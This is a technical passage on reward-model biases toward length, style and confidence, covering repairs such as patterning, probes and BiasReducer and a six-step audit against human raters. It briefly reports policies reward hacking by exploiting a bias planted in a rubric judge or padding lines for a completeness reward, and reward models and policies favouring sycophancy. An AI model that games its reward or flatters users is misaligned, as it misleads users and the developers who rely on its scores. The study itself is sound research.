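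Across five training runs of a Gemma 2 9B reward model, average accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Normal fell by 1.5 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, fell by 1.4. The method closed more than 60% of the gap between Easy and Hard, but it didn't make the reward model more accurate overall. The researchers used RM-Bench to calculate the weights, so RM-Bench is not an independent test of the method.

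The averages combine very different outcomes:

| Type of prompt | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Safety prompts that deserve an answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

The result is best in Chat, where Easy and Hard are almost equal and Normal is slightly higher than before. Easy and Hard are still about nine points below Normal, so style may still influence individual choices, though no longer in one consistent direction. Code hardly changed.

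The repair made the reward model noticeably worse on safety prompts that deserve an answer. For these prompts, the right response is usually a full answer and the wrong one a short refusal, so a preference for length had been useful. Wang and colleagues traced most of the harm to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed this by ablation. Removing a preference for descriptive detail could cause a similar problem. If the training data contain many curt, dismissive replies that raters rejected, the repaired model could score such replies higher than before.

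A second version of the method set separate targets for each type of prompt. It gained less on Hard (10.2 points) but lost less on Easy (5.6 points). Overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points.

### A high score from the opposite bias

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting the training pairs by length alone. Hard accuracy ended up higher than Easy accuracy, and the loss on RewardBench 2 was much larger than with patterning. Shinoda and colleagues obtained a similar reversal with a length regression, which estimates the score a response of a given length usually gets and subtracts it.

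The table compares several repairs. Positive values in the last column mean the reward model favours rich style, and negative values mean it favours plain style.

| Reward model and repair | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, unrepaired | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | +38.6 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | +39.9 |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | +22.8 |
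| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −20.4 |
| Skywork, unrepaired | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | +41.6 |
| Skywork, SteerRM | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% | +27.4 |
| Skywork, crude subtraction | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% | −60.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, unrepaired | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | +45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | +17.0 |

The crude subtraction ranks first of these repairs on Hard accuracy, but it left the Skywork model barely able to choose the right answer when styles matched. The length regression ranks second. It left the ability to judge content almost intact but replaced a preference for rich style with a preference for plain style about half as strong.

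This can happen because the wrong answer in every Hard pair has the richer style. A rule that always chose the plainer response, regardless of content, would score 100% on Hard and 0% on Easy. Overall accuracy can also hide the reversal. For FsfairX, it was 71.3% both before and after the length regression, because the gain on Hard offset the losses elsewhere.

A repair aimed at ornate prose could fail in the same way. If researchers tested it only on pairs of condolences in which the more ornate one was worse, a reward model that penalised all description would get a perfect score.

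### Newer reward models that penalise length

A developer also needs to know which way a reward model is biased before correcting it. *One Bias After Another* tested five scalar reward models on school mathematics. For each question, a language model wrote a wrong answer of about 184 words, a right one of about 171 and a verbose right one of about 477. Verbosity shouldn't affect how often a right answer scores higher than the wrong one.

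An older reward model based on DeBERTa chose the right answer more often when it was verbose. Several newer models chose it less often when it was verbose, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and the researchers suggest that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias. A standard length penalty would make this bias against verbose answers worse.

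The researchers' own repair uses a *probe*, a direction in the reward model's final internal representation. They average the representations of verbose right answers, subtract the average for concise right answers, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p and the representation of a new response h. The repair is

new h = h − (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how far the response lies along the direction, so the edit removes only that component. Because the score is a weighted sum of the entries of h, the edit also removes the part of the score that depends on the direction, whether that part raised or lowered it.

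That is why one method could correct both biases. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between reward and length in the DeBERTa model fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In one of the newer Skywork models it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected if the edit removed a penalty. Mean accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers call this non-inferior, but they used a generous margin that allowed a loss of up to five points.

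The same approach reduced a bias against expressions of doubt. Before the repair, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When the researchers tried to align stated confidence with correctness in one Skywork model, the correlation between the two rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with the edit at full strength, but fell to almost zero at one and a half times that strength.

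Sycophancy was harder to correct. On questions the reward models could otherwise answer, they accepted a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct users or causing other losses. A caring tone may pose the same difficulty, because it suits some conversations but not others. Removing a direction for warmth would lower the score of the long reassurance to the man who can't get Thursday off, but it would also lower the score of a similar reply to someone who had asked for comfort.

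### When a correction moves the problem

Even a correction in the right direction can make another feature more common, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. After one feature is removed from the reward, training still optimises the policy for a higher score, so the policy may change other features that the reward model favours.

A simplified calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a reward model gives bonuses for length and for confident tone. In the starting model's responses, both features follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. If the reward adds the bonuses together and nothing else in it is related to either feature, the formula for the best possible policy gives

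change in average confidence = (confidence bonus + ρ × length bonus) / β

The change in length follows the same formula with the bonuses swapped. The table shows the changes with both bonuses at 0.4, then with the length bonus removed, with β set to 1. Changes are in standard deviations from the starting model.

| Correlation in the starting model | Length, before → after repair | Confidence, before → after repair |
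|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (longer responses sound less certain) | +0.2 → −0.2 | +0.2 → +0.4 |
| 0 | +0.4 → 0 | +0.4 → +0.4 |
| +0.5 (longer responses sound more certain) | +0.6 → +0.2 | +0.6 → +0.4 |

The repair makes the policy more confident only in the first row, where the length bonus had been reducing confidence because longer responses tended to hedge. The second bias can grow in this way only if the edited reward still favours the second feature and that feature tends to decrease when the first one increases. Replacing one bias with the other is harmful if true quality also falls.

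Lamparth and colleagues use a broader definition. They count any change in another spurious feature as redirection, so the last row would qualify even though both biases weakened. If quality also improved, they would call the result a "contaminated success".

In their main theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful repair from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the researchers know the true quality of every response. The table also illustrates this. The reward model and the repair are the same in every row, so a test on a fixed set of responses would give identical results, but the outcomes differ because the starting models write differently.

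### Shorter answers and more confident mistakes

The same researchers tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
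| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and quiz accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

A policy trained to be brief could plausibly drop expressions of doubt, both because they take up space and because reward models tend to score them lower. This corresponds to the first row of the earlier table.

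But stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Brevity itself may have reduced accuracy, if shorter answers left less room to work out the facts. Asking the original model to answer in about 170 tokens would help separate the two explanations.

The penalty was also very large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an eight-point gap means odds of almost 3,000 to 1. The researchers chose this value without estimating how much the reward model favoured length, and *One Bias After Another*, which shares authors with this study, describes the same model as overcorrected against length. The experiment therefore shows that a strong length penalty can harm other qualities, but not that removing a measured preference for length would do so.

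Shinoda and colleagues' results may include a second example. When they used GRM to label training data, a fixed length penalty raised the average number of exclamation marks in Gemma's replies from 0.50 to 0.66, and the length regression raised it to 0.62. With FsfairX, neither correction raised it. The labels don't explain the increase, because the length penalty had reduced the share of preferred responses with more exclamation marks from 68% to 59%. The increase might be a side effect of shorter, chattier replies, or it might be noise.

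A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined replies to Reddit users whom readers had judged to be at fault, and found that replies endorsing the user were about 125 characters shorter than others, after controlling for the model and prompt. But in their training experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts together, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But when responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt were compared, as in best-of-n selection, four of the five models ended up favouring shorter responses. In three of those four, the new correlation was stronger than the original one.

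Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on such repairs reported enough evidence to rule out that one bias had replaced another. Twelve showed that the trained policy had improved, but did not show what happened to a stated set of other features. This is a gap in testing and does not show that those repairs failed.

### Choosing corrections for each dataset

Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer can correct for several features at once, which should make it harder for one bias to replace another. It covers length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. It changes only the weights that turn the reward model's final representation into a score.

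The researchers train an encoder, similar to a sparse autoencoder, with a dedicated dimension for each feature. They use measured differences between responses and controlled rewrites to train each dimension to represent its feature. For each feature, they then find a direction in the reward model's representation that varies with it, and decide how strongly to reduce the score's dependence on that direction. They limit the strength of each edit so that accuracy on ordinary held-out preferences does not fall too far.

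For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the features by how strongly each relates to the scores and how much its correction would change them, then corrects for the highest-ranked features. This step needs no human preferences, and 100 examples gave the same selection as the full dataset in 89% of trials.

| Test | Before | After combined edits |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs only | 52.5% | 60.8% |
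| Arena votes that conflict with style | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |

The Arena test leaves out votes that follow the usual taste for style, so it could miss a loss on those votes. If the conflicting votes made up 40% of the total, a 12-point loss on the other 60% would cancel out an 18-point gain on them. The limit on held-out accuracy makes such a large loss less likely, but a matching test on votes that agree with style would settle the question.

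Training two policies gave some evidence that the edit did not replace one bias with another. Qwen3-4B's average response grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. The edited model also led to fewer responses judged sycophantic (4%, compared with 8%) and slightly higher average quality (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). For Llama-3.2-3B, length and sycophancy were also lower with the edited model, and quality was almost unchanged.

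Reducing verbosity didn't increase sycophancy in either policy. However, the reported training results don't include confidence, the feature that changed in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses, so people haven't confirmed the improvement. The seven features also leave out warmth and descriptive detail, so a policy could come to rely on either without BiasReducer detecting it.

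### Rewards designed for fidelity

Other approaches try to reward emotional and contextual fidelity directly, because removing a bonus for detail does not train a reward model to detect contextual errors. Without the bonus, the model could still give a high score to a response that places a grieving daughter at her father's bedside when she was never there.

For stories, one option is a generative reward model like the one in *Rewarding Creativity*, which matched expert annotations more often than a Bradley-Terry model did. This shows that it was better at choosing between finished stories, but it doesn't show that a policy trained on its scores writes better ones. LitBench's reward model is a reason for caution, since it predicted Reddit votes far better than it predicted other readers' choices between new machine-written stories.

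Developers can also tell an LLM judge that more description is not better, much as Ding and colleagues warned their annotators about long replies. The instruction may have little effect, though, just as Chen and colleagues' rubric barely changed their judges' average accuracy. And a blanket warning could produce a judge that prefers bare prose. It would be safer to tell the judge to credit detail only when it draws on something the person has said or the story has established.

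Another option is to score several qualities separately and use the lowest score as the reward, so that the policy can gain only by improving the weakest quality. The reply in the earlier example scored 0.9 for understanding, 0.9 for warmth and 0.2 for meeting the need. Raising its warmth to 1.0 would add about 0.03 to an ordinary average and less than 0.01 to a harmonic mean, but nothing to the minimum.

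When the reward is the minimum score, a single unreliable criterion can determine it. Using the minimum also helps only if the scores measure different things. If the judge takes a caring tone as evidence of understanding and of meeting the need, adding warmth will raise all three scores.

For emotional support, the criteria could change during the conversation, as the person moves from wanting comfort to wanting practical help. A fixed rubric that always rewards validation would miss this change. But a model that chooses the criteria has to understand the conversation first. If it misreads the man's message about Thursday as a request for comfort, it will reward the wrong reply and give a plausible reason. Blind comparisons by people in the user's position would be the best test of whether changing the criteria helps.

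Written criteria don't prevent reward hacking either. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, policies exploited a bias that had been planted in a rubric judge. A reward for completeness may also have encouraged Gandhi and colleagues' policy to pad its lines. A criterion such as "refers to specific details from the conversation" could lead a policy to repeat everything the man said about his mother and brother without helping him with Thursday.

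## How to audit a reward model against what raters care about

Before training a policy on a reward model's scores, a developer can check whether those scores depend on the same qualities raters care about, and in similar proportions. Benchmark accuracy can't show this, because a reward model can score the preferred response higher most of the time and still favour detail at a greater loss of fidelity than people would accept.

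| Step | Use in published work |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the qualities behind raters' choices | Published methods exist |
| 2. Measure how far raters agree | Common, though many studies of RLHF leave it out |
| 3. Correlate the reward with human ratings of each quality | Published for feedback on stories |
| 4. Vary detail and fidelity separately in one reply | A proposal, with a related test of LLM judges |
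| 5. Select replies by reward and have people judge them | Published for a single number of candidates, and extended here to several |
| 6. Report uncertainty, genres and groups of raters | Standard statistics, applied here to detail and fidelity |

### Step 1: find the qualities behind raters' choices

An auditor who starts with a list of criteria will learn only about those criteria. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, instead have a language model infer them from preference data. Their method, also known as Auto-Rubric, has four steps:

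1. The language model reads a prompt, two responses and the recorded choice, then writes criteria that would explain the choice.
2. A judge compares the responses using those criteria. If it picks the wrong one, the language model revises the criteria, up to ten times.
3. An algorithm pools the criteria from many pairs and selects a small, varied set.
4. The language model groups this set into five broad dimensions, each with specific checks.

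To select a varied set, the algorithm turns each criterion into an embedding and maximises

coding rate = ½ × log det(I + EᵀE / (ε² × m))

Here E holds the embeddings of the m selected criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. With embeddings of length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The formula does not include how many choices a criterion explains, so an auditor has to count those separately.

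The method produced a dimension called "Narrative & Context Fidelity" from 70 comparisons in HelpSteer3, a dataset labelled by people. A judge using this dimension checks that a response keeps the requested voice, stays consistent with earlier turns and avoids abrupt changes of tone. The dimension favoured one response in 72% of held-out pairs and matched the label in 68% of those, the highest match rate of the five dimensions. Removing it lowered the judge's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for the clarity dimension.

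The 72% seems high, because the comparisons came from general conversations and probably included few stories. In one example, the judge used the dimension to assess whether an Indonesian recipe called for the right soy sauce. The dimension may therefore cover a much broader idea of context than its name suggests, or partly reflect overall quality.

A second set of criteria, from data scored by GPT-4, had no dimension for narrative fidelity. This could mean that GPT-4 gives it less weight, but the prompts also differed, and repeated runs on human-labelled data produced different criteria each time. Benchmark accuracy would not have revealed the gap, because with one judge the two sets averaged 84.6% and 84.4% across four benchmarks.

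Auto-Rubric does not collect raters' reasons for their choices. A criterion passes if it leads the judge to the recorded choice, so "uses more vivid imagery" could pass even if the rater chose the reply because it fitted the conversation. An auditor should therefore also ask raters to explain their choices in their own words before showing them a rubric, then compare their explanations with the rubric's criteria.

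Both lists can miss a quality that never varies in the sample. If every reply fits its conversation, for example, no choice will depend on fit, so the sample needs some replies that misread the person or the story.

### Step 2: measure how far raters agree

How much raters agree with each other affects how closely any reward model could match them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. They first practised scoring and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session, then used a shared rubric with eight factors, each scored on a five-point scale.

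The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. The researchers treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor. The ICCs for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, with empathy at 0.204.

Averaging several raters' scores reduces noise:

ICC of the average of k raters = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

For empathy, averaging the scores of three psychiatrists gives a reliability of 0.435, and it would take 12 psychiatrists to reach 0.75. But Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is the wrong way to handle this disagreement. In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether a reply would encourage someone to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. An average of their scores may not represent any of these views.

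Some of the disagreement was about how strictly to score. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for making the chatbot's limits clear, because few explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 for this factor, which the researchers interpret as some raters scoring high when others scored low. However, alpha can also be negative when raters' scores differ by a constant amount, and a rater who gives almost everything a 2 is not ranking the responses in the opposite order to the others.

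*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) separately measures whether LLM judges rank responses in the same order as clinicians, whether their scores match the clinicians' scale, and whether they are more lenient. For an audit of a Bradley-Terry reward model, order matters more than leniency, so raters should choose the better reply in each pair. A strict rater and a generous one can then make the same choice. The psychiatrists in the study did not compare pairs, so it doesn't show how often they would have agreed if they had.

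Even when raters compare pairs of replies, a reward model can agree with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other. Suppose 75% of raters prefer the same reply in each pair. Two raters chosen at random agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular reply matches a rater 75% of the time. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a study of an AI counsellor, two human raters had an agreement score of 0.675, where 1 is perfect. A language model scored 0.770 with one and 0.877 with the other.

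Better questions may make ratings more consistent. In *VERA-MH* (2026), clinicians using its rubric to judge the safety of simulated conversations had an agreement of 0.77. Its developers say that asking narrower questions in a set sequence helped LLM judges agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. But emotional qualities seem harder to agree on. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters had an alpha of 0.761 for the stage of recognition a chatbot had reached, but only 0.350 for emotional support. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), trained students rated four dimensions of empathy and agreed least about emotional reactions and reflection.

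An auditor who keeps only the qualities that raters strongly agree on could therefore end up with a list of surface features. Raters would agree almost perfectly on the number of adjectives in the harbour condolence, for example. They might also agree on a quality because they share a shortcut, which only a slower second reading would reveal.

### Step 3: correlate the reward with each human dimension

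A reward for one quality should track human ratings of that quality (convergent validity) and track ratings of other qualities less closely (discriminant validity). Psychologists check both with a matrix of correlations, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did for personality questionnaires given to language models.

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, provide such a matrix for reward models. They trained language models to give writers feedback, using three separate reward models:

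- *Priority*: the feedback addresses the story's most serious problem.
- *Specificity*: the feedback is about this story and wouldn't apply to others.
- *Actionability*: following the feedback would improve the story.

The combined reward was the average of the three. To check the rewards, five people with writing or editing experience each rated the same 600 pieces of feedback. They also rated how constructive each piece was overall. The table gives the correlation between each reward and each human rating.

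| Human rating | Priority reward | Specificity reward | Actionability reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Specificity | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Actionability | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Overall constructiveness | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

To find out what a reward measures, an auditor has to read down its column in the correlation table, comparing its correlations with each human rating. The priority reward correlates slightly more with human ratings of specificity (0.37) than with those of priority (0.35), and the combined reward correlates more with specificity (0.47) than with overall constructiveness (0.43). Stahl and colleagues correctly point out that each human rating correlates most strongly with its matching reward, but that comparison runs along the rows, which show which reward best predicts a given human rating.

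The difference of 0.02 for the priority reward could easily be noise, as each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.07. The training results are more concerning. On one set of test stories, training on the combined reward raised the average priority score from 0.668 to 0.930, and the score also rose on the other two sets. Human ratings of priority rose only from 4.23 to 4.24 out of 5. A policy trained on actionability alone got a lower score from the priority reward, 0.884 on the same stories, but people rated its priority at 4.45, so human ratings had room to rise further than they did with the combined reward.

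The combined reward also seems to weight the qualities differently from people. People's ratings of overall constructiveness were most closely related to actionability, then priority, then specificity, whereas the combined reward tracked specificity most closely. Specificity may be the easiest of the three to detect, because the rating guide gives top marks to feedback that names characters, quotes lines or mentions unique plot points. On its original test data, the specificity reward correlated with human ratings at 0.865, compared with 0.537 for priority.

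A column of correlations can be misleading if some human ratings are more reliable than others. Noise in a rating lowers its correlations with other measures, and dividing by the square root of the rating's reliability corrects for this. Suppose the ratings had a reliability of 0.5 for priority and 0.7 for specificity. The priority reward's correlations would become 0.35 / √0.5 = 0.49 with priority and 0.37 / √0.7 = 0.44 with specificity, so the correlation with priority would now be the higher of the two. Stahl and colleagues report only an overall alpha of 0.31, so their results can't be corrected for each quality separately.

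The same method works for a reward model that gives only one score. The auditor correlates that score with human ratings of descriptiveness, emotional fidelity and contextual fidelity, then correlates people's overall preferences with the same ratings. If descriptiveness correlates most strongly with the reward but least strongly with preference, the model probably overvalues detail. The auditor should compute these correlations across replies to the same prompt, because averages for whole systems can hide mistakes on individual replies.

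When good replies tend to be good in several ways, correlations can't show which quality the reward responds to. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, warns that high correlations between traits partly reflect real differences in ability, so they don't prove that a rater is confusing the traits. Raters may also differ in how sharply they distinguish between qualities. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the correlation between scores for empathy and for clear limits was 0.90 for one psychiatrist but only 0.05 for another. An auditor therefore needs replies that are strong in one quality and weak in another.

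### Step 4: cross detail with fidelity

The controlled rewrites described earlier change one feature at a time. Testing two features in every combination also shows how a reward model weighs one against the other. This requires four versions of a reply: plain and fitting, detailed and fitting, plain and unfitting, and detailed and unfitting.

The table uses the first example, the grieving woman who quarrelled with her father a week before he died. Its numbers are all invented. In a real audit, the human values would come from fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to people's choices between the versions, so they would be on the same kind of scale as the rewards.

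| Version | Reply | Reward | Human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, fitting | Of course you do. The two of you weren't finished talking. | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Detailed, fitting | Of course you do. Your thumb finds his name before you remember. The two of you weren't finished talking. | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Plain, unfitting | Of course you do. At least you parted on good terms. | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Detailed, unfitting | Of course you do. Your thumb finds his name before you remember. At least you parted on good terms. | 2.3 | 0.3 |

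Adding the same descriptive sentence raises the reward by 0.9 points, whether or not the reply fits. Replacing the ending that doesn't fit with the one that does raises it by 0.6, so the reward model gives this detail 1.5 times as much weight as fidelity. For people, the corresponding effects are 0.1 and 1.3, a ratio of about 0.08. Multiplying every reward by a constant would leave the model's ratio unchanged, so the comparison doesn't depend on how spread out its scores are.

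| Comparison | Reward model's predicted choice rate | People's choice rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed over plain, equal fit | 71% | 52% |
| Fitting over unfitting, equal detail | 65% | 79% |
| Detailed and unfitting over plain and fitting | 57% | 23% |

The last row shows the fault most clearly. The reward model scores the detailed reply that gets the quarrel wrong slightly above the plain, fitting one, though people choose the plain one more than three-quarters of the time. The model would still look fairly good on ordinary accuracy, because it gives the higher score to the version most people prefer in five of the six pairs that the four versions form.

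People are almost indifferent to the descriptive sentence, so the reward model's preference for it comes either from the model itself or from its training data, which different people labelled.

Testing detail and fit in every combination can reveal preferences that an average would hide. Suppose detail adds 0.4 to people's rating of a reply that fits and subtracts 0.4 from their rating of one that doesn't. Its average effect across the two cases is zero, so a reward model that ignored detail would match the average even though people care about detail in both cases.

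*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) comes close to this design. It argues that a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and change it when a small edit alters that quality. Across seven LLM judges, the average score was 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. The judges usually detected when a claim covered more situations, but largely missed increases in certainty. The study did not test scalar reward models or vary descriptive detail.

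Two of its precautions would also be useful here. People rather than a language model decided which way each edit should change the verdict, and the researchers set the required level of agreement in advance. They also used different families of language models to write, check and judge the edits. For condolences, people who have read the conversation should confirm each version's label.

The descriptive sentence also makes the reply longer. To measure how much of the 0.9 is a bonus for length, the auditor can add a pair with an equally long but undescriptive sentence, such as "Many people find themselves doing this". The ratio of 1.5 depends on how much detail the auditor adds and how serious the misreading is, so it is useful for comparing the reward model with people on the same texts, but not for measuring how the model weighs detail against fidelity in general.

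This step can miss faults that involve other kinds of detail or misreading, so an audit needs many sets of four. It also doesn't show how often a policy would write each version. The reward model in the example still gives its highest score to the detailed, fitting reply, so optimising the score won't necessarily lead to more misreadings if the policy can easily write such replies.

### Step 5: select by reward and let people judge

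Best-of-n selection tests the reward model on replies that the policy actually writes. For each prompt, the auditor generates 64 replies and uses the reward model to pick the best of the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Raters then compare each pick with the first reply, a baseline chosen without the reward model, and aren't told which is which. If the reward model tracks what raters value, its picks should win more often as it chooses from more replies.

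Results at a single value of n can be misleading. Suppose the policy writes plain, fitting replies 50% of the time, detailed, unfitting ones 30%, plain, unfitting ones 15%, and detailed, fitting ones only 5%. With the rewards from the previous example, selection has these effects:

| Candidates | Selected reply is detailed | Selected reply is unfitting | Average human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 45% | 0.95 |
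| 4 | 82% | 64% | 0.75 |
| 16 | Almost 100% | 44% | 1.03 |
| 64 | 100% | 4% | 1.55 |

With four candidates, there is usually a detailed misreading and often no detailed reply that fits, so selection makes the replies worse. With 64, a detailed reply that fits is almost always available. An auditor would see little change in misreadings if they tested only 16 candidates, but a large drop if they tested only 64. Real rewards would vary within each type of reply, so the pattern would be less regular.

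Fein and colleagues compared the best and worst of 64 stories, and Xia and colleagues tested selection from 16 candidates. Both had people judge the results, but neither varied the number of candidates to find when people stopped preferring the ones with higher reward.

Raters should not know how the auditor selected a reply or which model wrote it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. Raters should also see the full conversation and ideally answer a simple question about it before rating the reply. In the example, the question might be whether the woman and her father were on good terms when he died.

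Best-of-n selects from what the current policy already writes, so it cannot reveal habits that training creates. Those require monitoring during the run. Judging one reply at a time also hides repetition, such as the "Okay" openings in Baldo and colleagues' counselling run. Raters would notice such repetition more easily if they saw ten selected replies to different prompts together.

### Step 6: report uncertainty, genres and groups of raters

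With 200 independent pairs, a choice rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.069

A sample of 200 pairs is enough for the main result in the crossed example. If people choose the detailed, unfitting reply in 23% of the pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points, and the reward model's 57% is far outside it. But the sample is too small to show that people like the detail at all, because raters with no preference could easily produce a rate of 52%. In log-odds, people's preference for detail would be 0.1, with an interval from about −0.18 to 0.38. Even the top of that range is well below the reward model's 0.9.

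Votes on the same prompt provide less information than the same number of votes on different prompts. Suppose an audit collects five votes on each of 40 prompts, and votes on the same prompt correlate at 0.3. The 200 votes provide about as much information as 91 independent ones, since 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 91, and the margin of error rises to about 10 points. An auditor can account for the correlation by resampling whole prompts when calculating the confidence interval.

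Auditors need to report results separately for each genre, because an average can hide large differences. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, an LLM judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with human scores across three tasks, but the correlation was 0.58 for image generation and only 0.16 for making up acronyms. The psychiatrists' disagreement also varied by topic, with an average deviation of 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for those about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, although their figure for hallucinations is slightly higher than that for suicidal thoughts.

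The psychiatrists' disagreement also depended on which chatbot wrote the responses, and they disagreed especially about empathy in responses from Grok-4. Auditors may therefore need to repeat an audit based on one policy's responses when the reward model scores a different policy.

Groups of raters can have opposite tastes. If half of a fiction audit's readers choose the more descriptive story 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, the average is 50%. A reward model with no preference for description would match that average but suit neither group. An audit of emotional support might separate the ratings of clinicians, people who have been in a similar situation and people who haven't. The auditor can then decide whose preferences should count for a given use, or train the reward model to take the user's wishes into account.

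Splitting the data makes each result less certain. Dividing 200 pairs equally among four genres leaves 50 in each, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reporting eight genres for each of three groups gives 24 results, and on average about one of their 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance. The auditor should choose the most important comparisons in advance and collect enough pairs for those.

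These intervals cover only sampling error. They don't account for unrepresentative prompts, a misleading question or raters who all read too quickly. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would narrow the intervals without correcting those problems.
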